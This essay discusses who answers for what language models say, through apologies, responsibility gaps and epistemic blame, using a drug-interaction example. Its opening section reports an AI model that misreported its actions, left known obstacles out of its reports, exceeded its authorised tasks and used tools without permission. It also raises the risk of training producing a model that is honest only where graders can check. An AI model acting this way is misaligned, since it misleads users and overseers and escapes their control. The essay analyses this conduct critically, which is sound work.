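These distinctions bear on OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools and services without asking, even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work.

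OpenAI could justify this decision with an assessment, without showing that the model had lied. If a model reports running a test and the computer's log shows that it didn't, the report is false, and users can't rely on it. That is true whether the model intended to mislead anyone, was indifferent to the truth or had lost track of what it had done. It is also true whether or not the model could have reported its work correctly on that occasion.

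Whether the model is "deceptive" matters more for deciding how to fix it. A better record of its actions might help if the model loses track of them, but not if it registers that it skipped the test and still writes that it ran it. In that case, a better record might even make its false reports more convincing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will look for the root cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. Friedl and colleagues' theorem is a reason for caution about the reinforcement learning, because rewarding reports that graders find accurate could produce either a model that reports its work honestly or one that is accurate only where the graders can check.

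Checking for false statements will also miss some misleading reports. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to their system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. MASK would not count such omissions as lies, because it tests only a model's statements. But a user who reads that a job is finished, and isn't told that part of it failed, can end up with the same false belief as if the model had lied.

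## Who answers for what a language model says?

A user who receives a misleading report will probably want an explanation. She would know whom to ask if a colleague had written it, but if a language model wrote it, she can question the model, the company that trained it or the company that deployed it. It is not obvious which of them owes her an explanation.

The model is the easiest party to question, because it will nearly always reply. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a post on an online forum, points out that until recently anything that could give reasons could also be held responsible. Nobody had to check whether the ability to give reasons guarantees responsibility, and language models may be the first things that can give reasons but can't be held responsible.

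### An error and a retraction

Suppose a woman who takes simvastatin asks a model whether she can also take azithromycin. The model tells her not to. She asks why, and it replies that azithromycin blocks the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin. She quotes the leaflet, which says azithromycin hardly affects this enzyme. The model apologises, withdraws the warning, says it confused azithromycin with clarithromycin and promises to be more careful. A week later she asks the same question in a new conversation and gets the same wrong warning.

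*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) gives three core conditions for being responsible for a judgment: it must be attributable to someone, its reasons must be statable, and counterexamples must be able to change it. The first conversation seems to meet the second and third conditions, but it is less clear that the warning was attributable to the model.

| Part of answerability | What the model did | Is it present? |
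|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | It cited the enzyme | Yes, though this may not be what produced the warning |
| Revising | It withdrew the warning | Yes, if the leaflet changed its answer and not just her objection |
| Owning the claim | It wrote "I" and apologised | Disputed |
| Keeping to the correction | It repeated the warning a week later | Not here, and disputed for models with memory |
| Having something at stake | It lost nothing by being wrong | Disputed |

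Chatbots apologise even when they can't identify the mistake, so an apology from one need not mean that it is owning a claim. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz describe an October 2024 conversation with Microsoft's Copilot. The user said that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost $130. Copilot said it was really sorry, then asked what the topic had been. Newer models may be more careful, but anyone who apologises for every complaint is trying to smooth things over rather than admit a particular mistake.

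Magnus and colleagues compare such apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, in which a person admits the facts, accepts responsibility, identifies the principle she violated and commits to doing better, among other things. At the other extreme is a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold. Magnus and colleagues think chatbots can offer only the bank's kind, however elaborate the wording. One reason they give is that a speaker doesn't gain beliefs about herself by repeating what other people have said about themselves.

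This shows that writing "I was wrong" is not enough to own a claim, but it leaves open whether a model could do more. Suppose the model had also told the woman to ask her doctor for a different antibiotic. If it withdrew that advice along with the original claim, without a reminder, it would at least be keeping track of which claims it had made and what depended on them.

Keeping to the correction depends partly on memory. Some chatbots can draw on earlier conversations, so a note about azithromycin might prevent the second warning. But the note would help only this woman, whereas a pharmacist who learned that the warning was wrong would stop giving it to anyone. Magnus and colleagues add that better performance later would not show that the apology had expressed a change of heart.

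Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's point that a model has no interests, so losing credibility cannot be bad for it. A reply to the forum post adds that language models cannot make amends or pay penalties, and do not persist as one coherent thing. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could punish a model, but they matter less for whether it can be answerable. A retired pharmacist who no longer cares about her reputation loses nothing by being wrong about azithromycin, but we can still ask her why she believes what she told us. She has other interests, so the example doesn't prove that something with none could be answerable. It does suggest that the point of asking for reasons doesn't depend on the threat of a penalty.

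### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet has a more basic objection, which would apply even to a model that never forgot a correction:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. An agent can bear commitments only if it has intrinsic intentionality and can regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has the free will that moral responsibility requires.
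4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot regard their actions as their own.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet uses "intrinsic intentionality" to mean being about something for the system itself, not only for the people who interpret it. He thinks a thermometer's reading lacks this. Regarding an action as one's own involves being able to acknowledge or repudiate it. Someone who breaks a promise can later recognise that she broke it, whereas harm she causes during an epileptic seizure expresses no commitment of hers.

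Keshet supports the claim about language models with arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad. Searle argued that a system can manipulate symbols according to rules without understanding them. Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that can relate them only to other symbols. Keshet doubts that models escape Harnad's problem by also processing images or sound, citing studies in which text still dominated such models' answers and the models described things that were not there. This part of his case may not last, because it depends on how well current models use images.

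Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it causes in turn. Keshet replies that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. Most functionalists can agree, since they also care about how the internal states work. If Keshet means that such a system doesn't use its states to guide its later reasoning, researchers can test for that. If Keshet means that it lacks conscious understanding, the reply needs a further argument that only conscious beings can be responsible.

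He replies to compatibilists that language models don't meet even the compatibilist conditions for freedom, because statistical correlations rather than reasons determine what they write. But a statistical process might still respond to reasons, just as a pharmacist can base her answer on a drug's leaflet even though her neurons determine what she says.

Keshet is more persuasive about ownership, which many compatibilists also require. He describes a model that writes in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justifies breaking them in another, but can't reconcile the two or treat either as authoritative. The repeated azithromycin warning is a similar case. People contradict themselves too, but a pharmacist who found she was giving advice she had already withdrawn would have to resolve the contradiction. The model has no conflict to resolve until someone shows it both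 conversations.

This is a strong reason not to blame the model, but a weaker reason not to ask for its grounds, since on Hieronymi's account a believer is answerable simply for having settled a question. Keshet would resist separating blame from requests for grounds, because he treats being able to answer for an action as part of being responsible for it. But the woman's question about the enzyme was a sensible way to find out whether the warning had any support, and it exposed the mistake without accusing the model of anything.

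### Would more control bring more responsibility?

Keshet's conclusion concerns models that predict and sample text. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) consider what might be true of later systems. They use "belief" broadly to mean a state that disposes a system to reason and act as if something were true, and say little would change if we called such states "belief-like" instead.

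People are commonly excused for bad beliefs because they cannot choose what to believe and because they have limited time, memory and powers of reasoning. Ma and Valton point out that neither excuse applies as straightforwardly to AI systems. A system might delete information from its memory, which people cannot do at will, and it might process far more evidence and commit fewer fallacies. If these limits reduce human responsibility, a future system without them might bear more responsibility for its beliefs than a person does.

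The ability to delete information seems less important than greater powers of reasoning. A juror who could erase her memory of a fingerprint would have a new way to go wrong, and we could blame her for using it, but she would be no better at judging what the fingerprint shows. Greater powers of reasoning remove excuses. A pharmacist who has not read every study of azithromycin can say that nobody has the time, but that excuse would not apply to a system that could read them all in a minute.

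Losing an excuse matters only for something that can be at fault. A calculator rarely makes mistakes, but that doesn't make it responsible for its sums. Ma and Valton accept this, since they say future systems would bear the greater responsibility only if they had the relevant kind of agency. The assumption about fallacies is also doubtful for present language models. Keshet cites a 2025 paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which found that models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions.

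Ma and Valton think that, for now, designers or deployers will generally be responsible. They discuss COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies. Some philosophers think a prejudiced belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. If Borden's score wronged her in this way, we still have to ask who wronged her. The program produced the score, but developers built the program, a court system chose to use it, and a judge who adopted the score would have held the belief himself.

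### Words that nobody stands behind

In 2004, Andreas Matthias described an elevator that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The elevator has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor control what it did. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, because people look for someone to hold responsible and find no suitable candidate.

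Löhr argues that chatbots create a special gap of this kind, a "speech act responsibility gap". Speech acts are things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising and ordering. They normally create commitments to particular people. If you promise to mow your neighbour's lawn and don't, your neighbour can complain in a way that a stranger cannot. The model's promise to be more careful seemed to give the woman this sort of claim, but it isn't clear against whom.

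Some philosophers, including Philip Nickel, Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, think a chatbot's words can commit only the people or companies behind it. Löhr agrees about simple transactions. He imagines an advanced version of Amazon's assistant Alexa. If you order chocolate through it and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But if Alexa tells you that the sun is shining when it isn't, or agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't, Löhr thinks it makes no sense to complain to Amazon, because the company sold you a product that has to learn from its mistakes, and the product works as advertised.

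He concludes that we must either extend our idea of responsibility to cover some chatbots, or admit that they don't really speak and that we have no words for what they do. He prefers to extend the idea.

Löhr excuses the company too quickly. Amazon might be unable to predict that dinner will be cold on Tuesday but still know that the assistant often fails to turn on ovens. The elevator analogy is also weaker for the many language models whose weights stay fixed while people use them. The company had trained the model that gave the azithromycin warning, and could have tested it on common drugs before releasing it.

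There may also be a middle way out of the dilemma. Magnus and colleagues discuss Fintan Mallory's idea that users engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat a chatbot's output as assertion. When a friend tells you to look above Orion's belt, the story helps you find the right stars even if neither of you believes there is a hunter in the sky. Similarly, we can treat the output "azithromycin is unsafe with simvastatin" as an assertion and then check whether it is true.

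Magnus and colleagues think it is no use pretending that a chatbot is sorry when it apologizes, because the pretense tells us nothing about the world beyond the chatbot. The same seems true of its promises. "I promise to be more careful" is useful only if the system will make fewer mistakes, and only the developer can ensure that. A model that cannot carry a correction into the next conversation would do better to say so than to promise improvement.

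### Who should fill the gap?

The main proposals give the woman different people to turn to:

| Proposal | Who answers for the false warning? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a proxy speaker | The company behind it | The company may neither know nor believe what the model says |
| Extend responsibility to the model | The model | It isn't clear what holding it to a commitment would involve |
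| Make a human principal answerable | Whoever put the model to work | The principal may not know why the model gave the warning |
| Build systems whose claims people can check | Nobody, unless we add one of the other proposals | A written explanation may not show what produced the claim |

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) develops the proposal about human principals. If an AI system does harm, the principal must first explain her conduct. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it. An online pharmacy could explain, for example, that it had tested its assistant on common drug combinations and told customers to check with a pharmacist. It could not cite the assistant's apology as a defence.

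Courts have begun to settle some of these questions. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) describes a German case in which Google's AI summaries falsely said that two publishers were scams. Google argued that it warns users to double-check, and that its AI only conveys what other people have written. The court held Google liable, partly because the summary contained claims that no one else had written. Google plans to appeal. Boyd contrasts this with an American case in which the court rejected Character Technologies' claim that its chatbot's output was protected speech. He observes that companies describe their chatbots as speakers or as mere conduits, depending on which helps their case.

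The German ruling gives the publishers someone to sue, but it doesn't supply the reasons for the false claim. Löhr doubts that companies could supply them, because a learning system is opaque even to its makers. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) similarly argues that we can at best explain a model's output approximately, and lists random sampling among the features that make responsibility hard to assign. But because the system is deterministic, a company that keeps the full prompt, the random seed and the exact software can rerun the azithromycin conversation to find out what the warning depended on. This won't always give a complete explanation, but the company can investigate the error more thoroughly than anyone could investigate a pharmacist's.

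Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, ask what would make an AI system worth trusting as a source of knowledge. The authors work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so they have an interest in the answer. They require three things:

- **Competence.** Experts have tested the system in the relevant field, and it can tell established facts from speculation.
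- **Falsifiability.** It can give an audit trail showing how it reached a claim, which sources it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would make the claim false.
- **Virtuous behaviour.** It avoids false statements, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its views when it should.

They say a system can meet these requirements whatever its inner states are like, so they can set aside Keshet's question about meaning. They also want institutions around the system, including public records of major updates and ways to retract false outputs. Unlike the model's apology, such a retraction could also protect the next customer.

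This would clearly have helped the woman with the leaflet. An audit trail might have shown at once that the model had consulted no source on azithromycin. But Marchal and colleagues admit that present models often write plausible explanations that don't match how they reached their answers, and that a detailed explanation can give users too much confidence. They also describe a source worth trusting without saying who must apologise or pay when it fails. Their account still needs a human principal or a company to take that responsibility.

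*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that once developers can foresee the risk of unfaithful explanations, they have to disclose it and work to reduce it. On this view, a company can't excuse itself by saying that everyone knows not to believe a model's explanations, because that would mean the risk was foreseeable.

A reasonable way to divide responsibility would be by what each party could have known and changed. The developer answers for how it trained and tested the model, and for what it told customers about the model's reliability. The pharmacy answers for using the model to give medical advice and for any instruction it gave the model to protect sales. If the pharmacy told the model to play down dangers, the developer may have a good excuse, unless it knew that pharmacies were doing this. We can still ask the model for its grounds, but both companies still have to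 give their own.

### What would it mean to blame a model?

After the second warning, the woman stops trusting the model about medicines. According to Cameron Boult, trusting someone less is a typical way of blaming her for a bad belief, if we judge that she deserves it. Philosophers call this epistemic blame, and it need not involve anger. Someone who learns that a colleague picks stocks by consulting a fortune-teller may calmly decide to ignore his financial advice.

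Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, argues that lowering our trust in someone is a preventative measure, not a form of blame. He borrows an example from Daniel Greco, who imagines that his mother is senile and has sent money to an email fraudster. Greco would not blame her, but he would check her next investment tip. Heil compares lowered trust to taking away a driving licence, which a court can do to prevent accidents even if the driver's illness excuses what he did. On his view, we lower our trust to keep unreliable people from spreading false beliefs, so doing so is appropriate only if we expect them to make more mistakes.

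Heil's account fits the woman's response better. She can check the model's next warning against a leaflet without first deciding whether the model had a commitment or could have answered otherwise. It is also easier to justify expecting more mistakes from the model than from a person. One slip by a pharmacist is weak evidence of what she will say tomorrow, but a model that runs deterministically will repeat its mistake to everyone who enters the same prompt.

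Even so, the comparison with the mother isn't exact. Heil says that lowered trust has an unpleasant consequence for its target, but it probably has none for a model. Many philosophers also distinguish trust from mere reliance. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, reports the widely held view that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. If that is right and models can't be held accountable, the woman never trusted the model in the full sense. She relied on it as she might rely on a thermometer, and now she relies on it less.

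It is hard to know how far to lower that reliance. When a physicist says something foolish about face masks, we can doubt him about medicine and still believe him about physics, because we know roughly how human expertise divides up. It is harder to generalize from a model's mistakes, since a model that confuses two antibiotics may be excellent on a third. Magnus argues more generally in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots present a new challenge to the strategies we use with familiar sources. The safest policy is to rely on the model less for questions like the one it got wrong, and to test it on some whose answers one already knows.

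Heil notes that people often criticise someone they have come to trust less, which may help that person improve. Criticising the model can improve its answers for the rest of the conversation, but unless the system stores the correction, the woman would do more good by reporting the error to the developer. It also makes more sense to resent the developer than the model. If the developer already knew about the azithromycin error and kept quiet, she has good reason to resent it, and a regulator might fine it. If it had tested the model carefully and missed this one drug, it still owes her an explanation and a correction, but she may decide that it doesn't deserve blame.
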